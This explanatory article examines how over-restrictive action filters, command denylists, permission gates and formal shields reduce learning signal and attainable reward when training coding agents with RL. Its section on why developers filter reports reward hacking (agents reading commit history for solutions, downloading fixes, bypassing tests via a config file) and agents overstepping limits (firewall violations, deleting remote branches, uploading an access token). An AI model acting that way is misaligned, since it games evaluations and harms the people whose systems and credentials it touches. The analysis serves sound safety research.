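# Over-restrictive action filters in agent training and their cost to capability

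## What action filters do during training, and what counts as a false positive

An action filter is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes and lets it run, refuses it, or replaces it with another. The agent here is usually a language model with tools such as a command line. Developers use filters in finished products and during training, while the agent is learning by trial and error. A filter that refuses too much does a particular kind of harm during training, because the agent learns only from what it managed to do.

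An action filter prevents an agent from taking a dangerous action, whereas a penalty lowers the agent's score after it has taken one. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists blocking actions as one of three types of safety method, along with changing the reward and adding a second function that tallies costs.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) for language models alternates between having the current model attempt a batch of tasks and adjusting its weights according to the scores, as Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL*. A rollout is one complete attempt, from first action to final score. The policy is the agent's current rule for choosing actions, expressed as probabilities. Each update shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more reward.

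In the running example, which is invented, an agent receives a copy of a software project and a bug report. The `build` folder holds compiled files from an older version, which hide the effect of any fix until the agent deletes them. The tests need a package that isn't installed. The faulty code is on a maintenance branch, a parallel version of the project in the version-control program git. The agent therefore has to delete the folder (`rm -rf build`), install the package (`pip install`) and switch branches (`git switch`), which are all routine steps for a programmer.

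In a rollout, the model reads the bug report and writes a command. A surrounding program runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, and returns the output as text. The model reads the output and writes the next command, perhaps for dozens of turns. Each rollout gets its own sandbox so that its edits don't interfere with other rollouts.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon scores an agent's work after the agent stops. The trainer extracts the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second sandbox made from the same starting image, runs the project's tests there and sends the resulting reward to the learner. Amazon's sandbox service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. At that volume nobody can read the commands as they run, so any supervision of single actions has to be automatic.

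The score carries little information. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on repairs of this kind. In the first run, a rollout earned 1 if the test suite passed and 0 if it did not. A rollout that failed because a filter refused one command would therefore get the same 0 as one that failed because the model misread the bug.

### Where a filter sits, and what forms it takes

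A filter can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or it can let the agent choose freely and intervene before the action runs. The shielding literature calls these pre-shielding and post-shielding. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls the first action masking and divides the second into action replacement and action projection. Action replacement substitutes any safe action, such as a random one or the output of a failsafe controller, while action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

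Masking works best when developers can list the possible actions. A game offers a handful of moves, but a command line accepts almost any string, so filters for language-model agents mostly check an action after the agent chooses it. Developers can still fix the form of an action in advance. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) make their command-line agent follow a set template as it generates each response, and check the command itself later.

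Substitution also works badly for language-model agents, because a command like `rm -rf build` has no obvious nearest safe neighbour. The filter usually refuses the action and returns a message. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a guardrail of this type. When it blocks an action, the computer's state stays the same, and the agent receives a short explanation and proposes something else, up to a fixed number of retries. The explanation matters because an agent that gets only a bare error may mistake the refusal for a fault in the machine.

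Four forms of filter recur in the research. One is the formal shield, which developers compute from a written safety condition and a mathematical model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. An open valve adds up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres, well before any water could spill.

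A command filter uses an allowlist of commands that may run or a denylist of commands that may not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six major coding-agent products and found that five had default rules, with between 10 and about 150 rules each.

A permission gate requires approval for each action from a classifier, a model or a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a gate for its coding agent in which a classifier checks every tool call for destructive actions such as mass deletion. Anthropic has since made this mode the default on several subscription plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Unlike a fixed rule, a gate can check a command against the user's request. Gates also make errors, which researchers have measured on agents that had already been trained.

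Network isolation cuts the sandbox off from the internet, either completely or except for named services. The block applies no matter which command the agent uses.

Developers often combine these forms. Su and Wen let the agent write only to the task's folder, remove the network connection, and add a command filter that rejects recursive deletion, which deletes a folder and everything in it.

### Why developers filter during training

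One reason to filter actions is that agents can do damage. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model named ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers one morning. The team matched the times of the traffic to episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The training curves had shown no sign of the problem. Verma's logs show less serious problems of the same kind, including attempts to change the protection flags on files, which can jam the sandbox. An Anthropic incident log includes cases from ordinary use, among them an agent that deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

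The other reason is reward hacking, which means earning the training reward without doing the intended task. Repair tasks typically come from public projects whose real fix is already published, so an agent with the project's history or internet access can look up the answer. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that an agent did both in a single training effort. It searched the git history for the commit with the solution, and it downloaded the finished source code from GitHub. Looking up the fix then earns the reward meant for programming, so training makes the agent more likely to do it again.

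*AuraForge* (2026) first hid the commits that contained the reference solution, but agents still exploited the rest of the commit history, so the researchers deleted all of it. Amazon's engineers found an agent using a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, which requires neither commit history nor network access.

Preventing damage and preventing reward hacking justify different rules. If the trainer throws the sandbox away after every rollout, a mistaken deletion inside it ruins one attempt and little else, so the damage argument for banning `rm -rf` is fairly weak there. The argument is much stronger for restricting network access, because harm can spread outside the sandbox. The risk of reward hacking depends on where the answer is, so even a perfectly sealed sandbox does not prevent it if the answer is inside. Verma gives both reasons for a single command filter, saying that it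 keeps the sandbox sound and stops the agent from winning by sabotaging the tests.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a legitimate action that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful or forbidden action that it lets through. Suppose a developer wants to block every recursive delete and writes a rule that refuses any command containing `rm -r` or `rm -rf`. The running example has four possible outcomes, shown below.

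| | The rule blocks the command | The rule lets the command through |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate action** | False positive: `rm -rf build`, which clears the stale compiled files | Correct pass: `ls build`, which lists the folder's contents |
| **Harmful action** | Correct block: `rm -rf src`, which wipes the source code that needs repair | False negative: `find src -delete`, which wipes the same code by another command |

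Both errors occur because the rule matches the text of a command rather than its effect, which is where the harm lies. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found 52 in which a filter's failure to account for effects played a part. They point out that to prevent deletion, a developer would have to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and countless others. A longer denylist blocks more of these but also more legitimate work.

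Even a filter that knew exactly what a command does to the files could still misjudge it, because the same effect can be right in one task and wrong in another. In the running example, `build` holds leftovers, but in another project it may hold handwritten build scripts, and then `rm -rf build` destroys part of the source. Similarly, switching to the maintenance branch is part of the job in the example, but if another task's repository has a branch with the published fix, `git switch` gives the agent access to the answer.

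Zhong and colleagues conclude that rules fixed in advance work poorly for agents, since the files an agent needs depend on the task. In one of their cases, an agent had too little permission and then too much. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Their evidence comes from public complaints, so it shows that such failures happen but gives little indication of how often.

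Developers also disagree about which actions are legitimate. The AuraForge set-up blocks package managers along with the internet while the agent works. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) calls a complete network shutdown unreasonable because agents need a connection to set up environments, read documentation and install packages. Both positions can be correct for their own tasks. Refusing `pip install` does not hinder the agent if the sandbox image already contains every package it needs, but it is a false positive in the running example, where one is missing.

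Formal shields allow a sharper definition of a false positive. For a given situation, let S be the set of actions that are truly safe and V the set that a verifier can prove safe. Krasowski and colleagues require V to lie inside S, so the shield never allows an unsafe action (a false negative), provided that its model covers everything relevant in the real environment. Its false positives are the actions in S but outside V, which are safe but which the verifier cannot prove safe. The design accepts these false positives to rule out false negatives. A shield's permissiveness is how much safe behaviour it leaves available, and shield theory has formal measures of it. Command filters have no comparable guarantee and make both kinds of error.

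### Three separate costs

The complaint that a filter "hurts capability" can refer to three different losses.

The most visible effect of a false positive is that the task fails immediately. If the filter refuses `rm -rf build`, for example, the old files stay, the tests fail and the rollout scores zero. A fully trained agent would fail in the same way, and a developer can measure the loss by running one agent with and without the filter. The task can fail even when the agent's code is correct. Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real repair tasks, under several conditions. When the sandbox had no outbound network access, 11 patches received a different verdict, so on about 2% of the tasks the reward depends on the network setting as well as the code.

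Many false positives don't make the agent fail a task. A false positive matters when it blocks a needed action, one without which the agent cannot finish the task or succeeds clearly less often. If a filter stops the agent from deleting the build folder but the project has a `make clean` command that empties it, the agent loses a turn and carries on. One task in Su and Wen's collection asks the agent to split a log file into one file per date. This doesn't require recursive deletion, so their ban on it doesn't hinder the agent on that task.

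A second loss is that the agent never learns the skill. RL strengthens behaviour that appears in successful rollouts, and an action that the filter always refuses cannot contribute to one. An agent that gets round the ban by renaming the stale folder may pass every test without ever practising how to clear a folder properly. A model may also fail a task because git is banned without losing any skill, if it already learned to handle branches in earlier training.

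The third loss is that the trained agent behaves worse once the filter is removed. Alshiekh and colleagues faced this problem when deciding what reward a refused action should receive. The trainer can punish the action or give it the reward that the safe substitute earned. Under the second scheme, the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", because the filter, which they call a shield, always blocks them. Punishment teaches some avoidance but doesn't guarantee it, so they keep the shield running after training in both cases.

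This loss can occur without any false positives. Even a filter that blocked only `rm -rf src` and its equivalents, and never made a mistake, could still produce an agent that keeps trying them because its attempts had no consequences. A looser rule would let the agent complete the tasks it had failed and practise the skills it had missed, but it would not change that habit. Coding agents are at risk whenever a developer trains them in a sealed sandbox and then releases them onto working machines, where git, the network and the delete command all function.

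## How a blocked action stops the agent from learning

How much learning a refused action costs depends on how the trainer turns the scores of rollouts into changes to the model.

### What a training update changes

Most trainers of language-model agents use policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of individual tokens, the word fragments that make up a command. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the most common of these methods, writes the update as a sum with one term for each token in the sampled output, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the reward. A command that appears in no sampled output has no term in that sum. Its probability can still change because all commands share the same weights, but it does so regardless of whether the command is useful.

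The agent never generates a command that the filter masks. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that masking sets the gradient for the masked action's score to zero, so the agent doesn't learn to use the action or to avoid it.

If the filter instead refuses a command that the agent has already written, such as `rm -rf build`, the command's tokens are part of the rollout, and the trainer gives them the same credit as the agent's other tokens. If the agent fails after the refusal while other attempts at the task succeed, the update makes the command less likely. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes the same contrast in factory scheduling, where a masked action receives no gradient but a permitted action with a poor result loses probability. If the agent works around the refusal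 and succeeds, the update makes the refused command more likely, even though it never ran. In both cases, the score doesn't depend on what deleting the folder would have done.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that when training discourages an action where it is invalid, the effect spreads through shared features and suppresses the action in unvisited situations where it is valid. Trainers discourage the action more strongly if they add an explicit penalty each time the filter refuses a command.

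### Scoring rollouts against each other

The method from *DeepSeekMath* is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each task, the trainer samples a group of G rollouts and compares each one with the group's average:

advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the agent attempts the bug report from the running example eight times and passes the tests twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

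If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The outcome reward then contributes nothing to the update, although the original GRPO has another term that keeps the model close to a reference version and can still move the weights slightly. Variants of the formula have the same problem. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe for coding agents, compares each rollout with the average of the others and skips the division, but the advantages are still zero when all rewards are equal.

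Some training methods don't use groups. Wolfe notes that the developers of GLM-5.2 switched to a method with a critic, a model that estimates how well a rollout should go, so that they could train on individual rollouts. With a critic, a failed rollout can have a negative advantage even when every other attempt failed too. Training can then discourage what the agent did in that rollout, but there is still no success to reinforce.

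How often does a group contain both successes and failures? If each rollout succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the answer is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

A group of G independent rollouts, each with success probability p, is useful for learning only if some succeed and some fail. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, where the subtracted terms are the chance that all rollouts fail and the chance that all succeed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and shows that it peaks at p = 1/2. For small p it is roughly G × p, so halving the success rate on hard tasks roughly halves the number of useful groups.

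A filter lowers p. Let s be the agent's success rate when the filter makes no mistakes, m the number of needed actions that the filter checks, and f the probability that it wrongly blocks any one of them. The rollout succeeds only if the filter lets all m actions through and the agent does everything else right, so the reduced rate is

s' = s(1 − f)^m

In the running example, suppose the filter checks deletions and package installations but ignores git, so m = 2. An agent with s = 0.3 and eight rollouts per task gets a signal from about 94% of its groups if the filter makes no mistakes. If the filter wrongly blocks each of the two commands 30% of the time, the success rate falls to 14.7%, and about 72% of groups give a signal. If the filter always blocks both commands, no groups give a signal.

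### Random and systematic false positives

A false positive is random if the filter sometimes blocks a legitimate action and sometimes allows the same action. This can happen when a permission gate uses a classifier whose output depends on the wording of the command or the text before it. A false positive is systematic if the filter blocks the legitimate action every time, as a fixed rule against `rm -rf` does.

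Random false positives slow learning, but a developer can largely make up for them with more compute. In the coding-agent set-up of *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), the trainer collects rollouts until it has 32 groups of eight whose rewards are not all identical. If every task were like the example, it would need to sample about 34 groups with a perfect filter and about 44 with the random one, or roughly 30% more rollouts. The effect is larger on harder tasks. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time gets a signal from 15% of its groups, and the same random filter cuts that to under 8%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes drawing more samples for hard tasks to get a signal from them more often, which would help here too.

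If a filter consistently and wrongly blocks an action that a task requires, more compute will not help the agent learn the task. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems that the model almost never solves a "dead zone" and notes that at exactly zero success "no amount of sampling extracts signal".

The success rate on a task can also start near zero because the agent lacks the skill, but in that case training on other tasks may raise it. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 3,200 software tasks. Ordinary GRPO raised the share it solved of the 1,771 hardest from 0.2% to 6.4%. Practice on other tasks had raised s in the formula. A fixed rule instead sets (1 − f)^m to zero, so s(1 − f)^m stays at zero however good the agent becomes.

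The exception is a task with a permitted route around the block. Let d be the chance that the agent finds such a route after a refusal. Each needed action then succeeds with probability 1 − f(1 − d) instead of 1 − f. If the filter always blocks one needed action and the agent finds another route one time in five, the task succeeds 6% of the time and 39% of groups of eight give a signal. GRPO can use that signal to train the agent, but it will reinforce the detour and not the blocked command.

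The table compares these cases for an agent with s = 0.3.

| What the filter does | Success rate | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 4 with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30% | 94% | 75% |
| Blocks each of two needed actions 30% of the time, at random | 14.7% | 72% | 47% |
| Always blocks one needed action, but the agent finds a way round one time in five | 6% | 39% | 22% |
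| Always blocks one needed action, with no way round | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some indirect evidence suggests that undeserved failures can make training collapse as well as slow it down. Early in their RL stage, Song and colleagues found that about 20% of rollouts ran out of time, turns or text length before the agent submitted its work, and so scored zero. When they tested the unsubmitted code, about 24% of it was correct, so nearly 5% of all rollouts had solved the task and received nothing. The average reward declined and training eventually collapsed. Grading the unsubmitted code, at half the normal reward, kept training stable. These zeros came from budget limits rather than a filter, and the agents were also stuck in repetitive testing loops, so the undeserved zeros may explain only part of the collapse.

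### How failed tasks leave the training set

Groups with no signal also weaken the updates from other tasks. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that rollouts with zero advantage still count in the batch average, so if they make up half the batch, the gradient is half as large. Many trainers therefore discard these groups. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe, keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results. Adding this step raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 42 to 50.

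This kind of discarding lasts only for the current step. The task stays in the pool and may give a signal if the agent has improved by the next time the trainer draws it. Many developers also filter tasks by difficulty once, before training, and the tasks they remove then don't come back.

Song and colleagues filtered the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RL in which the model learns to imitate successful attempts. They had two stronger models attempt each issue 3 to 12 times with `git log` and `git show` disabled, then removed the issues that were solved in every attempt or in none. They also matched the distribution of the RL data to this filtered set. If the models could solve an issue only by reading the project's history, every attempt would have failed and the issue would have been removed.

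In the test of the difficulty filter, the fine-tuned model solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified with the filter and 54.2% without it. This gain must come from removing the issues that were too easy. The comparison model learned from a random sample of successful attempts, so its training data already excluded every issue that all attempts had failed. The test therefore gives no evidence that removing those failed issues helps.

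The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a filter on RL tasks. The team estimated each task's pass rate and removed "overly easy examples and noisy failure cases", without giving a cut-off or defining noise. A task that fails because a rule blocks a needed command could easily count as a noisy failure. Removing it fits the stated aim of concentrating on failures that carry information, since the agent can't learn from it, but the agent then misses the skill that the task would have taught.

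*Agent Lightning v1.0* ran its model four times on each candidate task, removed the tasks it solved every time, and kept about 5,000 with mixed results. It then added 1,000 tasks that had failed all four times, so that the set would not be too easy. This keeps hard tasks available for when the agent improves. But a task that the action filter has made impossible will use up rollouts for the whole run and earn zero reward.

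A handful of attempts is also too few to tell an impossible task from a difficult one. Cai and colleagues calculate that after K failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/K), at 95% confidence. That is about 1.2% after 256 failures, but 53% after four. In the running example, the agent fails four times in a row on 24% of occasions with a perfect filter, and on 53% with a filter that makes random false positives. With the second filter, a developer who discards tasks after four failures would permanently lose this one more than half the time, although the agent could have learned from it.

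The loss is easy to miss, because removing failed tasks raises the average reward on those that remain. Song and colleagues exclude a rollout from the update if it fails for a reason unrelated to the agent, such as a container not starting. A wrongly refused command is also weak evidence of the agent's ability, but in their set-up it produces a warning message, and the trainer still includes the rollout in the update.

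### Exploration coverage

Exploration coverage is the share of relevant situations and actions that the agent experiences during training. A filter reduces coverage by removing the blocked action, and it can reduce coverage much more by also removing the situations and actions that would have followed.

In the running example, if a rule blocks `git switch` and the agent finds no other way to reach the maintenance branch, it never opens the faulty file, edits it or sees how the tests respond, even though the filter permits all of those actions. If the rule blocked `pip install` instead, the agent could read and edit the code but not run the tests, so it would get no practice at correcting a fix that almost works.

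Suppose a task leads through ten situations, with one command between each and the next, and the filter wrongly blocks the third command. It has blocked one command out of nine, or 11%, but the agent reaches only three of the ten situations, or 30%. Any later false positives, such as a seventh command that the filter would also block, won't appear in the logs because the agent never gets that far.

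Random false positives affect coverage much less. If the agent has to get past three checks and the filter wrongly blocks it 30% of the time at each one, only 34% of rollouts succeed. But the chance that at least one of eight rollouts gets through is about 97%, so the agent still reaches the later situations, though less often.

Hou and colleagues provide evidence that an obstacle at one point in a task can hide an agent's ability to do the rest. When every rollout in a group failed, they restored one to an intermediate point and let a stronger model take over for a limited number of turns before the original agent continued alone. They tried three interventions per failed group, with three continuations each. About 31% of the interventions led to at least one success. In one case, the agent had passed 471 existing tests and one of the two new ones but still scored zero. After the best intervention,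 it completed the repair in all three continuations.

After the researchers also trained the agent on the helpful interventions, it solved 18.9% of the tasks it had initially failed, compared with 8.1% with ordinary GRPO. However, the obstacles usually took more than a single command to overcome. The interventions could last up to 30% of the average rollout, and when the researchers cut that limit to 10%, the share of attempts that produced a success fell from 31% to 11%. The agents also lacked skill rather than permission. The method would often fail against a fixed command filter, which would block the same command from the stronger model.

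The effect of lost coverage depends on whether other tasks teach the same skills. An agent that can't reach the tests in one project can practise debugging in another. If every project in the training set requires a package installation and the filter blocks them all, the agent has no other project in which to get that practice.

### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula for s' assumes that the filter's errors are independent, but they tend to cluster. Eight rollouts of the same task often contain the same command, and a filter that wrongly blocks it once will probably do so again. Suppose each task needs one particular action, and the filter wrongly blocks that action 30% of the time overall. If the errors are independent, about 85% of groups give a signal, and the agent can learn from every task. If the filter always blocks the action in 30% of the tasks and never in the others,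 the average is 66%, and the agent learns nothing from the blocked tasks. The false-positive rate is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it alone to determine how much learning the filter prevents.

An agent can also respond to a refusal by repeating the command. If the second verdict is independent of the first, a filter with a 30% false-positive rate wrongly refuses a needed command both times in only 9% of cases. In the example with two needed actions, this brings the share of groups with a signal back up from 72% to about 90%. Repeating a command doesn't help against a fixed rule, so the agent has to find a detour. The chance that it finds one changes during training, because GRPO reinforces the detours that work.

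The number of groups with a signal also doesn't measure the quality of that signal. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time without the filter produces a mixed group only 57% of the time, because it often succeeds in all eight rollouts. If the task needs two actions and the filter has a 30% chance of blocking each, the share of mixed groups rises to 99%. But in 82% of the failed rollouts, the agent would have succeeded without the filter, and the update makes those good attempts less likely. These errors partly cancel out over many groups, since a correct attempt still succeeds more often than a wrong one, but the updates become noisier.

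Finally, the formula assumes that the agent learned everything from RL, but a language model already knows commands like `git switch` from earlier training. Studies of mathematical reasoning suggest that RL often makes existing abilities more reliable without adding many new ones. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL made the model's most frequent answer over several attempts more likely to be right, but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. Cai and colleagues gave five models 256 attempts at each problem and found that ordinary RL lowered the share solved by 0.5 percentage points on average, although individual results ranged from an 18-point drop to a 24-point gain.

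If the mathematics results also apply to agents, blocking a command mostly keeps them from learning to use it reliably. With git, for example, an agent may not learn when to switch branches or what to do when unsaved changes prevent the switch. The loss would be greater for routines that rarely appear in text, such as the setup steps of an unusual build system. The mathematics results may also understate how much an agent can gain from RL, since a model that answers in text gets no feedback from an environment while it works.

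## How shield theory measures restrictiveness and the reward it gives up

More compute can sometimes make up for a weak learning signal, but a filter can also lower the best score that any amount of training could reach. Researchers who study formal shields have defined this loss precisely and worked out when a shield avoids it. They can do this because a formal shield comes with a model of what each blocked action would have done.

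### Computing a shield from a model and a rule

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety rule and an abstraction of the environment. The safety rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the water level always stays below 100 litres". The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that lists what could happen after each action. For their water tank, it covers the level in one-litre bands and the possible rates of inflow and outflow. It leaves out the heater's energy use because that affects the reward but not safety.

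The algorithm combines the two inputs into a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. The algorithm works backwards from the states that break the rule and marks every state from which the environment could force a violation. The remaining states are safe, because the agent can always avoid a violation from them. The shield allows an action if every possible outcome is a safe state, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition. The game for the water tank has 602 states. When the tank is nearly empty and the valve is open, the shield stops the agent from closing the valve, which would have to stay closed for three seconds while up to a litre a second drained away.

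Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield has minimal interference, meaning it forbids an action only if the action could endanger safety. For any blocked action, they construct an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which the action creates a risk that no later choice can remove. A shield with the same information therefore couldn't allow the action and still guarantee safety.

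This guarantee depends on the model. Suppose that at least half a litre a second always drains from the real tank, but the model allows for an outflow of zero. Opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, since the level could rise by only 4.5 litres in three seconds, but the shield would still block it. A shield with a coarse model can thus have minimal interference and still produce many false positives.

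It also treats any possible violation as unacceptable, however unlikely. In an environment with randomness, most useful actions may carry some small risk, and a shield of this kind would block them all.

### Strictness as a number

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replace the yes-or-no test with a threshold. For an action α in state s, let val(α) be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes α and then acts as safely as possible. Let optval be the lowest such value among the actions available in s. The shield allows α if

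δ · val(α) ≤ optval

where δ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strictness. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. Suppose the safest action has a 1% risk and another has a 4% risk. At δ = 0.5 the left side is 2%, so the shield blocks the second action. At δ = 0.2 it is 0.8%, so the shield allows it.

The rule compares each action with the safest one available, so it always allows at least one. A fixed cap on risk could block every action in a dangerous state. However, the rule doesn't limit the total risk, so a series of individually acceptable choices can still make a violation likely.

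The authors warn that shielding "may restrict exploration and lead to suboptimal policies". They add that accepting small short-term risks may allow efficient exploration and limit long-term risk. One of their remedies is to lower δ slightly when the agent stops making progress and restore it once progress resumes.

When a completely safe action exists, optval is zero, so the rule makes the shield block every action with any risk, for every δ above zero. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) observed this in the benchmarks in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, where changing δ made no difference. A coding agent would probably have the same problem, since it can nearly always do nothing, which is almost perfectly safe.

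A rule based on differences avoids this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) block an action if its estimated risk exceeds that of a backup policy by more than a margin η. With a margin of 1 percentage point, an action with a 0.5% risk passes even if the backup policy has no risk. They also note that a rule based on an action's total risk can be too conservative in states where the backup policy is risky.

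### Ceiling loss

A strictness setting doesn't reveal how much reward the shield gives up. For that, the useful quantity is the ceiling loss:

ceiling loss = value of the best safe policy − value of the best policy the shield allows

The value of a policy is its expected reward, which for a coding agent with pass-or-fail scores is its success rate. Ceiling loss compares the best possible policies, so it doesn't depend on how long the agent trains. It also excludes any reward that the agent could earn only by breaking the safety rule, since the best safe policy can't earn that reward either. If a shield blocks only unsafe actions, its ceiling loss is zero.

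The loss can also be written as a sum over the choices that the shield forces on the agent. Let V*(s) be the expected future reward from state s under the best safe policy. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected reward if the agent takes action a in that state and follows the best safe policy afterwards. The difference V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the value lost by choosing a. Then

ceiling loss = E[ Σ γ^t · (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)) ]

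where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards slightly less weight, and the average E is over rollouts of the best policy that the shield allows. The formula works because Q* equals the immediate reward plus the discounted V* of the next state. When the terms are added up along a rollout, the V* terms cancel except for the first, which leaves the best safe value minus the reward that the agent actually collected.

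The loss can arise before the step where the shield would intervene. An agent that has learned a deletion will fail may choose a different approach ten steps earlier, and the formula then assigns the loss to that earlier choice.

Suppose 40% of a developer's tasks call for deleting files. The best policy solves 90% of those tasks if it can delete files, and 50% if a filter blocks deletion and it has to use the best available workaround. The filter therefore lowers the best possible success rate by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on those tasks, and by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 across all tasks. If the agent can also solve 90% of the other tasks, its best possible overall success rate drops from 90% to 74%. Training can't raise the success rate of the workarounds above 50%.

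This loss might not show up in the training statistics. At a success rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures, so the agent has plenty of signal, but it is learning to use a worse method.

If the filter's errors are random, the ceiling falls by less. A gate that wrongly refuses 30% of deletions lowers the ceiling by 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.05, if the agent can't try again. If the agent can try once more and the gate's second decision is independent of the first, the loss is about 0.014.

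Ceiling loss also differs from permissiveness, which researchers often measure as the share of an agent's choices that the shield allows. If one command in 50 is a deletion, a filter that blocks only deletions allows 98% of commands but still has a ceiling loss of 16 percentage points. Another filter could block half of all safe commands with no ceiling loss if each blocked command had an equally good substitute.

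### Recovery regret

Some shields replace a blocked action with one from a backup controller, so the reward lost depends on how good the replacement is. Model predictive shielding, for example, simulates each proposed action to check whether the backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If it could, the action goes ahead, and if not, the backup controller takes over instead.

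Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a backup controller designed only for safety can be needlessly cautious. For example, it may stop a robot in front of an obstacle that the robot could have steered around. They define recovery regret as

RR = E[ 1_backup(s) · (V*(s) − Q*(s, backup action)) ]

where 1_backup(s) is 1 if the backup controller takes over in state s and 0 otherwise. If V* refers to the best safe policy, the term in brackets is the same loss per choice as in the formula for ceiling loss. But recovery regret is an average per step, and it follows the policy that the agent currently has. It can therefore fall during training as the agent learns to avoid situations that trigger the backup, even if the shield doesn't change.

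Adding a planner that searches n steps ahead for the safe action with the best expected reward reduces the regret. If the search is thorough enough, the regret is provably at most of order γ^n. If γ is 0.9, planning five steps further cuts this bound by about 41%. The search space grows exponentially with n, and with five steps the planner took about 0.4 seconds each time the shield intervened. The planner also needs a perfect, deterministic model of the environment.

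A command filter's backup action is crude. The filter does nothing and returns an error message, so the lost reward depends on whether the agent can find another good way to do the task.

### When a shield costs nothing at the ceiling

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't lower the highest reward a safe agent can reach. A filter is perfect if it changes an action only when the action would take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. The filter replaces each of these unsafe actions with a safe one, so the agent has the same options as a safe policy, with some of them duplicated. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary reinforcement learning problems also converges under the filter, even if the agent doesn't know that the filter exists.

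The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, rewards and filter don't change over time. A developer who updates a permission gate's classifier during training would break the last assumption. The filter also has to stay on after training. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that an overly restrictive safe set can hinder the task, and recommend the most permissive safety filter available.

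Their result covers rules that tolerate no risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for rules that allow harm with probability up to some limit p. Their shield gives the agent a risk budget, the highest probability of harm still permitted from the current state, which starts at p. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses the budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield enforces two conditions:

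- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, cannot exceed the current budget.
- No budget can be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

Suppose the current risk budget is 5% and the next action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The agent could keep a 5% budget in both, or take 10% in one and 0% in the other if zero risk is possible there. This lets it take more risk where the reward is greatest.

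By the theorem, every shielded policy that chooses actions based on the current state and budget keeps the total probability of harm at or below p. If the shield uses the exact minimum risks, the best shielded policy also earns as much as the best safe policy without the shield, so the ceiling loss is zero. In practice the shield uses upper bounds on these risks, and the loss approaches zero as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p.

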